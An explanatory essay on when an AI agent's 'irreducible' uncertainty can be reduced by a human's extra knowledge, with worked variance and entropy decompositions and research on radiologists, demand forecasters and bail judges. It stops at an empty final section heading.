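# Why noise that an AI agent cannot reduce may be reducible for a human

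## What does it mean to call an agent's uncertainty irreducible?

An AI agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf, such as by ordering stock, answering customers or booking travel. To act well, it has to predict things it does not know, and often it can only estimate a probability. Machine-learning researchers sort the uncertainty behind such probabilities into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge) comes from not having learned enough, and more data or a better model would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty (from *alea*, Latin for a die) is what would remain. People often call it irreducible, or noise.

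Calling an agent's uncertainty irreducible means that the agent cannot reduce it with the information it has. Someone with other information may be able to. Suppose a purchasing agent decides each month how much of product A to order, using only the company's sales records. Given those records, next month's demand is high or low with probability 0.5 each. The agent is calibrated, which means that its probabilities match the frequencies, so demand has turned out high in half of all months with records like these. The records do not show whether a certain client has signed a contract for next month, but the company's sales manager knows. For simplicity, suppose that demand will be high if the client has signed and low if not.

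The agent's uncertainty about product A is aleatoric by the usual definition. The manager has no uncertainty about it at all.

### Predicting an outcome from inputs

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes the standard account of how a program learns to predict. The program receives past cases, each pairing inputs X with an outcome Y. For the purchasing agent, X is the state of the sales records before a given month and Y is the demand that followed. The program also has a set of candidate rules for predicting Y from X, and a loss function, which scores how bad a prediction was once the outcome is known. It picks the rule with the lowest average loss on the past cases and applies it to the new one.

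A learner's prediction can go wrong because it has seen too few past cases to identify the best candidate model, or because none of its candidate models is good (for example, all are straight lines when the true relation is a curve). Hüllermeier and Waegeman count both as sources of epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is what remains even if the learner knows the true probability of each outcome given the inputs, written p(y | x). Unless one outcome has probability 1, the learner still cannot tell which will occur.

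Their example of aleatoric uncertainty is a coin flip, where even the best model can only give probabilities for heads and tails. For epistemic uncertainty, they ask whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure about the word as about the coin, but they can look the word up in a dictionary (it means head).

A probability alone doesn't show what kind of uncertainty an agent has. If a gambler knows that a coin is fair, she gives heads a probability of 1/2. If she knows nothing about the coin and treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely, she averages over the biases and gets 1/2 again. A thousand practice tosses would teach her a great deal in the second case and nothing in the first. An agent that reports "0.5" could be in either position, so researchers want a second number alongside the probability to tell them apart.

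### What more data leaves in place

With 20 comparable months on file, the purchasing agent's estimate of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.11. With 2,000, it would be about 0.01. More data make the agent more certain of the 0.5 estimate without making next month's outcome easier to predict. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) explains that this happens because the same input occurs with different outcomes, so more data only add examples of the same mixture.

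An uncertainty is irreducible, in the technical sense, when no number of further examples with the same inputs would shrink it. The definition does not cover whether some other fact would shrink it.

The textbook more loosely calls aleatoric uncertainty "an intrinsic property of the system being modeled", and then lists incomplete information among its sources. These claims are hard to reconcile, because missing information is a property of the observation, and the system itself may be perfectly definite. In one of the textbook's examples, a smudge covers part of a two-digit number, so the picture could show 41 or 11, with probability 0.5 for each. In another, a photograph of a ship has been shrunk to a thumbnail so coarse that people disagree about what it shows. Mucsányi and colleagues remark that there would probably be no ambiguity with the real object in view, except in the case of bad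 handwriting, where a 1 may look like a 7 even on the original sheet. Even then, whoever wrote the digit could presumably say which it was.

How much uncertainty an agent has depends on how it is measured. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Freddie Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2025) bases the measure on the decision the agent faces, defining uncertainty as the loss the agent should expect from the action that is best under its current beliefs. Variance and Shannon entropy are special cases. If the agent must name a single number and the loss is the squared error, the uncertainty is the variance. If it must state probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the uncertainty is the Shannon entropy. For product A, with high demand coded as 1 and low as 0, the variance is 0.25 and the entropy is 1 bit. Both are the largest values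 possible for a two-way outcome, and even unlimited sales records would not lower them.

### A new input makes a new problem

The discussion so far assumes fixed inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider what happens if the learner can add features. In their example, two classes of points lie along a line representing one feature and overlap in the middle, so a point there could belong to either class. Adding a second feature spreads the points over a plane, where the classes no longer overlap. This removes the aleatoric uncertainty in the overlap without more examples with only the first feature. A "contract signed" column in the purchasing agent's records would do the same for product A.

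Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a richer description, such as one with the extra column, lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit and needs more data. Ten yes-or-no columns make 1,024 possible combinations. An agent with 200 months of history would never have seen most of them and would have to guess how they bear on demand. An irrelevant column raises epistemic uncertainty without lowering aleatoric uncertainty. The same lack of knowledge can therefore count as noise under one description of the case and as something still to learn under another.

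Engineers who calculate the risk that structures fail had reached this view earlier. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) make the label depend on the modeler. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory (the engineers' word for aleatoric) if the modeler foresees none. They write that the concepts make unambiguous sense only "within the confines of a model of analysis", a phrase that Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote with approval.

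Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argue that the labels are still useful in practice because they show where effort could reduce uncertainty. They add that a wrong label can make a calculation inaccurate, because uncertainty about a shared factor makes random events correlated. For example, two beams might come from one batch of steel of uncertain strength. If the batch is weak, both beams are weak, so an engineer who treats their failures as independent will underestimate the chance that both fail.

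The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are even harder to apply to an agent that can hold a conversation. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a review of conflicting definitions published in ICLR Blogposts, gives the example of a chatbot. Given only the conversation so far, some of the chatbot's uncertainty about the right answer is irreducible, and therefore aleatoric. But the chatbot could reduce that same uncertainty by asking a follow-up question, which makes it epistemic. The review borrows a solution from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, in which the uncertainty is epistemic while the agent intends to keep asking questions, becomes aleatoric when it stops, and becomes epistemic again if it thinks of another question.

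The objection that a new column changes the problem, and so can be expected to change the uncertainty, has less force against the chatbot example than against the two-feature picture. The chatbot's input space already contains every text up to some length. When a user answers the chatbot's question, the input changes from one text in that space to another, without anyone having to redesign anything.

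Both conventions are workable. But to call uncertainty "epistemic" whenever a question might clear it up, the agent has to know what a person could supply, and it usually doesn't know that when it must decide whether to ask. Defining "aleatoric" relative to the inputs the agent has before it asks anything avoids this problem. Under that definition, the uncertainty about product A is aleatoric for the agent, whether or not the manager could reduce it.

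### Is any noise irreducible for everyone?

Hüllermeier and Waegeman treat a coin flip as random for everyone except Laplace's demon, an imagined intellect that knows the position and motion of every particle and can compute everything else from them. A strict determinist would say that the demon faces no aleatoric uncertainty about anything, so the term describes a limit on what humans can measure and compute. Most risk analysts treat an earthquake as aleatory, for example, but a complete enough map of the stresses in the rock and a large enough computer might remove most of the uncertainty. The opposing view appeals to quantum physics. On its standard reading, no earlier fact determines certain events, such as the decay of a single atom, and tiny differences of that sort might grow until they affect large things. The Product A example does not depend on which view is right, because it compares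 a program that has the sales records with a manager who also knows about the contract, and neither has the demon's knowledge. Whether or not the world is deterministic, the manager cannot predict a coin flip, and her knowledge of the contract is equally useful.

### The rule for when to ask

Designers use the distinction to decide when a machine should turn to a person. A trigger is a rule that makes the agent ask, or hand over the case, when some measured quantity passes a threshold. Hüllermeier and Waegeman cite work from 1970 on classifiers with a "reject option", which may decline to answer when their uncertainty is too high. They also point to active learning, in which a program requests labels for the unlabelled examples that would teach it most.

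A crude trigger would be based on total uncertainty and fire, for example, whenever no outcome has a probability above 0.8. Mucsányi and colleagues point out a problem with this in active learning, where a program may be very uncertain about a region of cases but have nothing left to learn there because the outcomes are mixed. Labels from that region cost money and do not reduce the uncertainty, so the program should spend its budget where the uncertainty is epistemic.

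To follow that advice, the program has to split its uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The most popular method compares several models, or several plausible settings of one model. The entropy of their averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of their individual predictions counts as aleatoric, and the remainder, which reflects how much the models disagree, counts as epistemic. If every model gives high demand a probability of 0.5, the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If half of them give it a probability of 0 and the other half 1, the total is again 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic, and more records should show which half is right.

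In practice, this split is only approximate. Bickford Smith and colleagues warn that with limited data, the averaged entropy is only an estimate, and sometimes a very poor one, of the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data. ICLR Blogposts reports that Mucsányi and colleagues tested twelve methods and found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the "aleatoric" and "epistemic" scores, so the two mostly rose and fell together.

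Applying this reasoning to questions instead of labels leads to a common rule that an agent should ask a person when its uncertainty is epistemic, but not when it is aleatoric. The argument is that answering takes the person's time, so a question is worthwhile only if the answer can reduce the uncertainty. Since aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible, asking about it would waste that time.

The argument is sound for active learning, because the human annotator supplies a label, which gives the program another labeled example like those it already has. The coarse thumbnails come from a dataset in which between 47 and 63 people judged each image, and they still disagreed about some of the images. They saw the same few pixels as the model, so there is little reason to expect one more annotator to resolve the disagreement.

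Unlike the annotator, the sales manager has seen something that the agent has not. The rule does not account for this because it measures only whether the agent lacks examples, and the agent has plenty. Its models all predict a 0.5 chance of high demand, so the epistemic part is close to zero and the trigger does not fire. The agent then orders on the basis of that even chance, although the manager already knows whether the client has signed.

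## How much of the agent's noise can a human's knowledge remove?

The manager could remove all of the agent's uncertainty about product A because demand followed the contract exactly. In practice, a client who has signed may postpone the order, and other clients may make up for one who has not signed. So suppose that demand is high with probability 0.9 if the client has signed and 0.1 if not, and that the client signs in half of all months with records like these. The agent, which sees only the records, still gives high demand a probability of 0.5. The manager's knowledge now removes only some of that uncertainty.

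Z is what a person knows about the case that the agent's inputs X leave out. Here, Z is whether the client has signed. The human-resolvable part of the agent's aleatoric uncertainty is the part that would vanish if the agent learned Z and knew what it implied.

### Splitting the variance

With high demand again coded as 1 and low demand as 0, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average outcome, which is 0.5 for an agent that sees only the records. Someone who also knew about the contract would forecast 0.9 or 0.1. The agent's error is the sum of that person's error and the gap between the two forecasts:

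Y − E[Y | x] = (Y − E[Y | x, Z]) + (E[Y | x, Z] − E[Y | x])

E stands for an average, and the bar means "given". To get the variance, square both sides and average. Squaring the right-hand side also produces a cross term, twice the product of the two brackets, but this averages to zero. In signed months the gap between the forecasts is always 0.4, while the better-informed person's errors cancel out, because 0.9 is the true average for those months. The same happens in unsigned months. What remains is the law of total variance, applied to cases with inputs x:

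Var(Y | x) = E[Var(Y | x, Z)] + Var(E[Y | x, Z])

E[Var(Y | x, Z)] is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. For product A it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, whether or not the client has signed. Var(E[Y | x, Z]) is the human-resolvable part. The better-informed forecasts, 0.9 and 0.1, each differ by 0.4 from the agent's 0.5, so this part is 0.4² = 0.16. The two add up to the agent's variance of 0.25, of which the manager can remove 64%.

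Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, derive this equation for data sets that omit a relevant feature and describe the resolvable part as an average squared bias. The agent's forecast of 0.5 is 0.4 too low in every signed month and 0.4 too high in every unsigned one. The forecast is calibrated only because these biases cancel across months that the agent cannot tell apart.

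The equation also applies when a person has a better version of something the agent already has. Gruber and colleagues consider a blurred image X of a sharp image Z. The uncertainty of a program that sees only the blurred image is the sum of two parts. The first is the average uncertainty that would remain if it saw the sharp image. The second is the variance among the predictions it would make from the different sharp images that could have produced the same blur. Someone with the original image can remove the second part.

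All of this holds whatever kind of fact Z is. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a short proof that the average variance given X and Z never exceeds the average variance given X alone. The proof requires only that these variances exist, so Z may be related to the agent's inputs in any way, or unrelated to them.

### Splitting the entropy

The agent's entropy, which starts at 1 bit for product A, splits in a similar way. Once the agent learns whether the client has signed, its probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 one way or the other, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. The reduction of 0.53 bits is the mutual information between the outcome and the contract, written I(Y; Z | x):

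H(Y | x) = H(Y | x, Z) + I(Y; Z | x)

Here H(Y | x, Z) is the entropy that remains on average after learning Z. Mutual information is symmetric between demand and the contract, so it cannot exceed the uncertainty about either of them. If the client signed in only one month in twenty, the entropy of Z would be 0.29 bits, and learning whether the client had signed could not remove more than that on average, however strongly demand depended on the contract.

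The manager thus removes 64% of the variance but only 53% of the entropy. If the agent only had to name the more likely outcome, her knowledge would cut its error rate from 50% to 10%, a reduction of 80%. The share of uncertainty that a person can resolve therefore depends on the decision at hand, as does the measure of uncertainty.

Sometimes a human's knowledge reduces the entropy but resolves none of the variance. Suppose that the agent also forecasts unit sales of another product, which always sells 100 units in months without a trade fair and either 50 or 150, equally often, in months with one. Half of all months have a fair, and only the manager has the calendar. Average sales are 100 with or without a fair, so the agent's best single forecast is always 100 and the resolvable part of the variance is zero. Yet the calendar cuts the entropy from 1.5 bits to an average of 0.5. Gruber and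 colleagues note that training with the usual loss functions would not select a feature like this, because it does not improve the forecast. It would still matter to an agent deciding how much spare stock to hold.

### Aleatoric uncertainty as a ceiling

Neither part of either split can be negative. The resolvable part therefore lies somewhere between zero and the whole of the agent's aleatoric uncertainty, which acts as a ceiling on how much of it a person's knowledge can remove. (A person might also teach the agent to read its own records better, but that would reduce its epistemic uncertainty.)

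A low ceiling means that nobody's knowledge can remove much noise on average. If the agent correctly gives high demand a probability of 0.99, the most that knowledge can remove on average is a variance of 0.0099, or an entropy of 0.08 bits. Even a small reduction may be worth having, though, if a mistake would be very expensive. A high ceiling allows a large reduction but doesn't guarantee one. The agent's uncertainty about a fair coin has a variance of 0.25 and an entropy of 1 bit, exactly as for product A, but the manager can remove none of it.

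*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026), a paper on calibrating groups of classifiers, suggests comparing epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty before spending money on data. If epistemic uncertainty dominates, collecting more examples has more potential. If aleatoric uncertainty dominates, measuring more features of each example has more potential, provided that there are promising features to measure. The comparison can't establish whether such features exist, so someone has to find that out separately, by thinking about what people might know or by testing it.

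How much of the agent's noise a person's knowledge can remove depends on what it adds to the agent's inputs, which can differ greatly from how well it predicts the outcome on its own. A manager who knows the sales history by heart could forecast product A about as well as the agent, but she would add nothing, because the agent has the same history. Knowledge that predicts nothing on its own can also remove all of the noise. Suppose that a client collects goods from one of two depots, chosen at random, and that the company must reorder only if the client picks the depot that has run out. The agent's records show which depot has run out, and the manager knows where the client will go. Either fact alone leaves the chance of a reorder at one half, but together they determine whether the company must reorder.

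### When the person may be wrong

Suppose now that the manager is wrong about the contract 20% of the time, whether or not the client has signed. When she says "signed", the client has signed with probability 0.8, so the probability of high demand is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. When she says "not signed", it is 0.26. Both forecasts are 0.24 from the original 0.5, so her answer reduces the variance by 0.24² ≈ 0.058, compared with 0.16 when she is always right. It reduces the entropy by 0.17 bits, compared with 0.53.

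A manager who is right four times out of five removes only 36% of the variance that a perfectly informed manager would. If she is wrong with probability e, her errors multiply the distance between the forecasts and 0.5 by 1 − 2e, which is 0.6 here. The variance removed is proportional to the square of that distance, so it is multiplied by 0.36.

| How often the manager is wrong | Probability of high demand after "signed" | Variance removed (of 0.25) | Entropy removed (of 1 bit) |
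|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0.160 | 0.53 |
| 5% | 0.86 | 0.130 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.102 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.058 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

An answer carries no more information about the outcome than the knowledge behind it, provided the answer depends on the outcome only through that knowledge. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. If the manager half remembers an email about the contract, rewording the question or analyzing her reply can't yield more about demand than her memory contains. A colleague who heard the news only from her can't add to what she knows, but a second person who learned about the contract independently can. If he is also wrong 20% of the time, his answer and hers together remove 0.085 of the variance.

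An answer can also convey less than the person knows. A yes-or-no reply carries at most 1 bit. If demand could take any of eight equally likely levels, the agent would start with 3 bits of uncertainty, and one such reply could remove at most 1 bit, even if the manager knew the exact level.

The figures in the table assume that the agent knows how often the manager is wrong and discounts her answer to match. Suppose instead that it believes her completely, forecasting 0.9 after "signed" and 0.1 after "not signed", although she is wrong 20% of the time. Its expected squared error is then 0.218, which is worse than the 0.192 it could have achieved but better than the 0.25 it had without asking. Its expected logarithmic loss is 0.98 bits, so it loses almost all the benefit of asking. If she is wrong more than about 21% of the time, an agent that believes her completely has a higher expected logarithmic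 loss than one that never asks.

### When an answer makes the agent less certain

Both splits describe averages over the answers a person might give. A particular answer can leave the agent more uncertain than before.

Suppose the agent gives high demand for a third product a probability of 0.05, which corresponds to an entropy of 0.29 bits. The manager knows whether the company is in talks with a large buyer, which happens in one month in ten. Demand is high with probability 0.5 during talks and is never high otherwise. If the agent asks the manager about talks, the answer lowers the entropy to zero in nine months out of ten and raises it to 1 bit in the other. The average entropy after asking is 0.1 bits, so the question removes 0.19 bits on average. The variance likewise falls from 0.0475 to an average of 0.025, although it rises to 0.25 in a month with talks.

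Heiss and colleagues give a similar example from an online property listing. A 1,000-square-foot apartment priced at 10 million dollars looks almost certain not to sell. If the agent learns that it is a penthouse on Park Avenue, the probability of a sale may move close to 0.5.

Gruber and colleagues work out when this can happen. For any inputs, at least one value of Z leaves the variance no higher than it was, but other values may raise it. The variance can rise only if Z moves the average forecast little compared with the differences in variance it reveals. In one of their examples, Z is a yes-or-no fact that shifts the outcome by 1. The variance is 0.4 without the fact and either 0.1 or 0.2 with it, so both answers reduce the variance. The same is true for Product A.

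An answer can help the agent even if it makes the agent less certain. In a month with talks, the agent's forecast of 0.05 was far too low, and it would have been caught short half the time. The other nine answers only move the forecast from 0.05 to 0, which would seldom change an order. So a designer who judged past questions by how much more certain the agent became would mark the most useful answer as a failure. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* likewise notes that a particular batch of new training data can increase uncertainty, so it defines the reducible part of uncertainty as an expected value over all the batches that might arrive.

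That expected value cannot be negative for an agent that interprets answers correctly, because the agent could always ignore the answer and act as it would have without it.

### When the agent does not know what the answer implies

Interpreting an answer correctly takes knowledge that the agent may not have. The calculations for product A used the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, but the company's sales records have no column for contracts. An agent trained on those records has never seen how demand differs between months with and without a signed contract.

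Suppose the manager truthfully says "signed", but the agent doesn't know what this implies. Its forecast stays at 0.5 and its expected squared error at 0.25. A perfect predictor that had the contract among its inputs would still have an expected squared error of 0.09, so only that much of the agent's error is now aleatoric. The other 0.16 is epistemic, because it comes from not knowing the best predictor. In bits, 0.47 is aleatoric and 0.53 epistemic. The answer has changed the whole resolvable part from aleatoric to epistemic uncertainty without reducing it.

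Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that adding an informative column to the training data causes the same exchange. Heiss and colleagues therefore avoid saying that "more data" reduces epistemic uncertainty. Extra rows (more examples) reduce it, but extra columns typically increase it.

There is less evidence for the effect of extra columns, or features, than for the effect of extra rows. Heiss and colleagues trained classifiers on smaller and larger sets of texts from six text-classification data sets. With more texts, the estimated epistemic uncertainty fell on all six data sets for their larger groups of classifiers and on five for their smaller groups. They did not vary the number of features, but they cite one earlier experiment in which adding features reduced aleatoric uncertainty, and they call for many more such experiments.

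The estimation error that the agent takes on in exchange for less noise depends on how strongly the fact affects the outcome. Gruber and colleagues give the standard breakdown of expected squared error into the variance of the outcome, the variance of the learner's estimate and the square of its bias. Learning about the contract lowers the variance of the outcome from 0.25 to 0.09. If the agent then estimates the probability of high demand from n past signed months, the variance of that estimate is 0.09/n. With ten such months it is 0.009, so the agent's expected squared error already falls by 0.151 of the possible 0.16.

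If the manager's information were weak, moving the probability only from 0.5 to 0.52 or 0.48, the resolvable part would be 0.0004. The agent would need more than 600 past months with each answer before the error in its estimates fell below that. At one order a month, this would take over a century. Until then, an agent that relied on its own estimates would do better to keep forecasting 0.5.

The agent could learn what an answer implies more quickly if a designer told it that a signature usually means a large order. Heiss and colleagues note that better prior knowledge also reduces epistemic uncertainty. The manager could also state the implication herself by saying that she expects high demand. The agent would then need to know how often her forecasts come true, rather than how contracts affect sales. It can learn this by recording each forecast with the demand that followed.

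## What do people know that an agent's inputs leave out, and does it improve decisions?

The manager's knowledge about product A is a single fact that she can pass on in one word. People also know a good deal about their cases that is harder to pass on. For example, a technician may hear that a pump is about to fail but be unable to explain what she hears. The form of the knowledge affects what an agent can do with it and whether anyone can check it.

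### Kinds of extra information

The signed contract is a local fact that nobody has entered where the agent can read it. Other examples are a closed road and a customer's plan to run a promotion next month. A person can state facts like these in a sentence, and a second person can usually confirm them.

Direct observation is harder to pass on. A nurse sees that a patient looks grey, or a technician hears a pump grinding. They can describe this, but "it sounds rough" conveys much less than the sound does. A recording of the pump would help more than a better description.

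Some knowledge shows only in the judgments people make. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called it tacit knowledge and argued that people know more than they can tell. Most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd but cannot say which features they go by. An experienced buyer may likewise sense that a supplier will deliver late. Since she cannot name the cue, she can give the agent only her judgment. As with the manager's forecasts, the agent can learn from past cases how often such judgments prove right. Until the outcomes come in, though, it cannot tell a hunch based on a real cue from one based on nothing. The next section describes a study that tested for such knowledge among emergency-room doctors.

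People can also tell an agent their own intentions, for which they need no evidence. If a traveler asks an agent to book a hotel in Lyon, she can say in one sentence whether she would rather stay near the station or near the conference, if she has made up her mind. If she has not, the agent's question prompts her to choose, and she may choose differently tomorrow. A person knows other people's intentions only as local facts. A sales manager may know that a client means to place a large order, but the client can still change its plans without telling the manager.

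### The broken leg

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl described a case that researchers still use to debate when a person should overrule a formula. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then someone reports that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would abandon the 90% estimate. *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) opens with a version by the surgeon Atul Gawande, who adds that no formula can account for the endless range of such events.

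If the professor has a broken leg on one evening in a thousand, knowing about it removes less than 1% of the variance in whether he goes. No designer would add a column for it, and the past cases would contain too few broken legs to learn from. But suppose that the professor always goes unless something unusual stops him, such as a broken leg, a burst pipe or a visit from his sister. Each of these events is too rare to deserve a column, yet someone who always heard about such events would have no uncertainty left about whether he goes. A person can have this advantage because she doesn't need to decide in advance which facts to collect.

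Meehl also warned that people who are allowed to overrule a formula find too many broken legs. Suppose that over a thousand evenings, the professor's neighbor correctly reports his one broken leg, which saves one error. On twenty other evenings, she predicts that he will stay at home because he looks tired, which makes no difference to whether he goes out. He still goes out on about eighteen of them, so she is wrong about eighteen times and the formula about twice. Overall she makes about fifteen more errors than the formula, even though she had useful information that it lacked.

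If both kinds of error are equally bad, she should overrule the formula only when her reason makes staying at home more likely than not. Tiredness that raised the chance from 10% to 20% would be relevant information, but it would not justify a different prediction. The threshold changes when one error is worse than the other. If wrongly ignoring an exception is 19 times as bad as wrongly assuming one, she should act on any exception with a probability above 5%.

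Building on that asymmetry, Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* that nobody should presume a rule fits a particular person merely because it is accurate on average. Before using a rule to make a decision that harms someone, a decision-maker should take care to rule out that the person is an exception, and should take more care when the harm is greater. They cite a 1976 decision in which the U.S. Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must first consider the individual's character and record. They add that an algorithm can repeat one mistake many times. If a popular hiring program misjudges an applicant, she may lose every job she applies for, not just the one she would lose if a single employer misjudged her.

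Cen and Raghavan want decision-makers to look for exceptions when the stakes are high. This is consistent with Meehl's warning that people who look for exceptions tend to see them where there are none.

Exceptions also have several causes, and a person's extra information addresses only one of them. Cen and Raghavan describe rules that fail on some people because the training data contained too few similar cases, the model was too simple, or circumstances changed after training. These are all failures of learning, so they are epistemic. The remaining cause, which they call partial observability, is that two kinds of people who need different treatment have identical inputs. For example, a department that admits graduate students by undergraduate major and grades cannot tell which applicants from other fields have years of relevant work experience. An expert who corrects a program may be supplying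 a missing fact of this sort, or she may be making better use of the same inputs.

### When nobody knows what a fact implies

A common argument for human judgment is that a person can take someone's unusual circumstances into account. Iakovlev and Liang built a mathematical model to find out how much this should be worth.

In their model each person has n yes-or-no traits, and a function f of all the traits fixes the outcome y, such as how ill the person is. Everyone who evaluates the person sees a few standard traits. An algorithm also sees a large share of the remaining ones, and it sees the same ones for everybody. A human evaluator has room for fewer, but she can learn different traits about different people by talking to them. Both forecast the average outcome among people who share the traits they have seen. The value of context is then

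v = max over H of u(ŷ(H), y) − u(ŷ(∅), y)

H is any set of extra traits small enough for the human to take in, ŷ(H) is her forecast after learning them, and ŷ(∅) is her forecast from the standard traits alone. The function u measures how good a forecast is for the person it concerns. Iakovlev and Liang take the maximum, which assumes that every conversation reveals the most helpful traits it could. This assumption favors the human.

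Context can improve a forecast a lot in this model. In one example, the outcome is c if the first two traits match and −c if they differ. An evaluator who knows only the first trait forecasts 0. If she learns that the second trait matches the first, her forecast becomes c. The two depots in the previous section worked the same way.

That result requires her to know that a match matters. Iakovlev and Liang then suppose that nobody knows beforehand how the extra traits relate to the outcome, so any relabeling of those traits seems equally plausible. They also hold the overall unpredictability of the outcome fixed as the number of traits grows, so more traits make the relationship more complicated without adding information in total. Under these assumptions, they prove that the expected value of context falls to zero as the number of traits increases.

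For example, suppose that a fair coin toss determines whether each combination of traits has an outcome of 0 or 1, and that the person wants the highest possible forecast. With two traits, of which the evaluator can learn one, the best choice raises the expected forecast from 0.5 to about 0.66. With 20 traits, of which she can learn up to ten, there are more than 600,000 sets to choose from, but even the most favorable one raises the expected forecast by no more than about 0.08. This is because, if she learns ten traits, 1,024 combinations of the other ten remain possible. Her forecast is then the average of 1,024 coin tosses, and nearly all such averages are close to 0.5. With 40 traits, of which she can learn 20, the gain is below 0.004.

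If the person wants an accurate evaluation and there are enough traits, an algorithm that sees more of them does better than even this idealized human. Iakovlev and Liang calculate that, under mild conditions, 14 traits are enough if the human sees 10% of them and the algorithm sees 90%.

The theorem doesn't apply to the broken leg or the contract, because people know beforehand what each implies. Iakovlev and Liang show that context can keep its value when people know the role of certain traits in advance, or when so few traits matter that a conversation can cover them all. They also conclude the converse, that if context is valuable somewhere, someone there must have had prior knowledge of what the extra facts imply. So the manager's news about the contract can be valuable, while her news that the client has repainted its offices probably is not, even though the agent lacks both facts.

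In their model, both evaluators draw correct conclusions from what they see, and neither has facts that privacy rules keep from the other. Researchers who study people at work find that both conditions fail in practice.

### Measuring the gain from extra information

A person who overrules a program and gets worse results may still have known something useful. The results reflect the gain from her information minus the loss from the errors she makes in using it. Separating the two takes an experiment or some clever statistics.

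*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports the cleanest measurement, from an experiment that controlled what 227 professional radiologists could see. The radiologists diagnosed past patients of Stanford's hospital system from chest X-rays. They saw each X-ray either alone or with the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), probabilities computed by an AI program, or both. The history could matter when, for example, an X-ray shows a cloudy patch, which may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is likely, and if not, cancer becomes more likely.

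Agarwal and colleagues measured the gap between each radiologist's stated probability and a reference diagnosis, coded as 0 or 1. The gap averaged 0.22. Access to the patient's history reduced it by 4.0%, a real but modest gain for information that doctors routinely rely on.

Five chest specialists at another hospital made the reference diagnosis, because no definitive test exists for most of these conditions. Like the radiologists, they had the clinical history, so some of the 4% may reflect both groups drawing the same conclusions from the same notes, whether or not those conclusions were right.

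The AI program saw only the X-ray but was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists still had information that the program's output lacked. Among patients to whom the program gave similar probabilities, radiologists working without it gave higher probabilities to those who had the condition. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that an ideal combination of the two would rank a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the program alone. Some of this three-point gain may not come from the clinical history, since the radiologists also looked at the X-ray and may have noticed things the program missed.

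Sales forecasters' work is much closer to the purchasing agent's. In many companies, software extrapolates from past sales, and a planner then adjusts the forecast to allow for what *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) calls market intelligence about exceptional circumstances. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products, all based in Britain. On average, the companies adjusted 75% of their forecasts. Outside the retailer, the adjustments lowered the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points.

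The size of an adjustment gives a clue to how much the planner knew, though nobody assigned market intelligence at random. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones made little difference or reduced it. Fildes and Goodwin explain that a large change takes courage because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong, so planners mainly make one when they have reliable news that is unavailable to the software, such as a coming promotion. Many of the small changes were just tinkering, and some seemed intended only to show that the planner had done her job.

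Bail judges offer a harder test because they overrule an algorithm in cases where the facts are unclear. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between 2016 and 2020. A points-based algorithm scored each defendant on factors such as age and criminal record and recommended release or detention. The judges saw the score and a written report with other facts, and they overruled the recommendation 18% of the time. By law, they were to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, so a good decision is fairly clearly defined.

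Some judges release more people than others, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. They counted how many of the people she released missed court or were arrested, and estimated how many would have done so if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. They had to estimate this because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Lenient judges release almost everyone below a given score, and the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift. The people these judges released therefore show how the whole group of such defendants would behave, and the researchers extrapolated from them.

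They estimate that 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. To find out why, they trained a model to predict judges' decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The predictions show what would happen if the judges consistently followed their own habits in using those inputs. The better and worse judges had almost the same habits, and following either group's would have led to slightly more misconduct than following the algorithm. But the better judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones, which suggests that they gained from facts the algorithm did not have. Among the people these judges released, the misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than under the algorithm.

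These judges probably weren't just lucky, because a judge's results in the first half of the period predicted her results in the second half. But the better judges also more often required defendants to get treatment for drug or alcohol problems, or to be supervised before trial, so part of their advantage may have come from preventing misconduct rather than predicting it.

### Losses from human inconsistency

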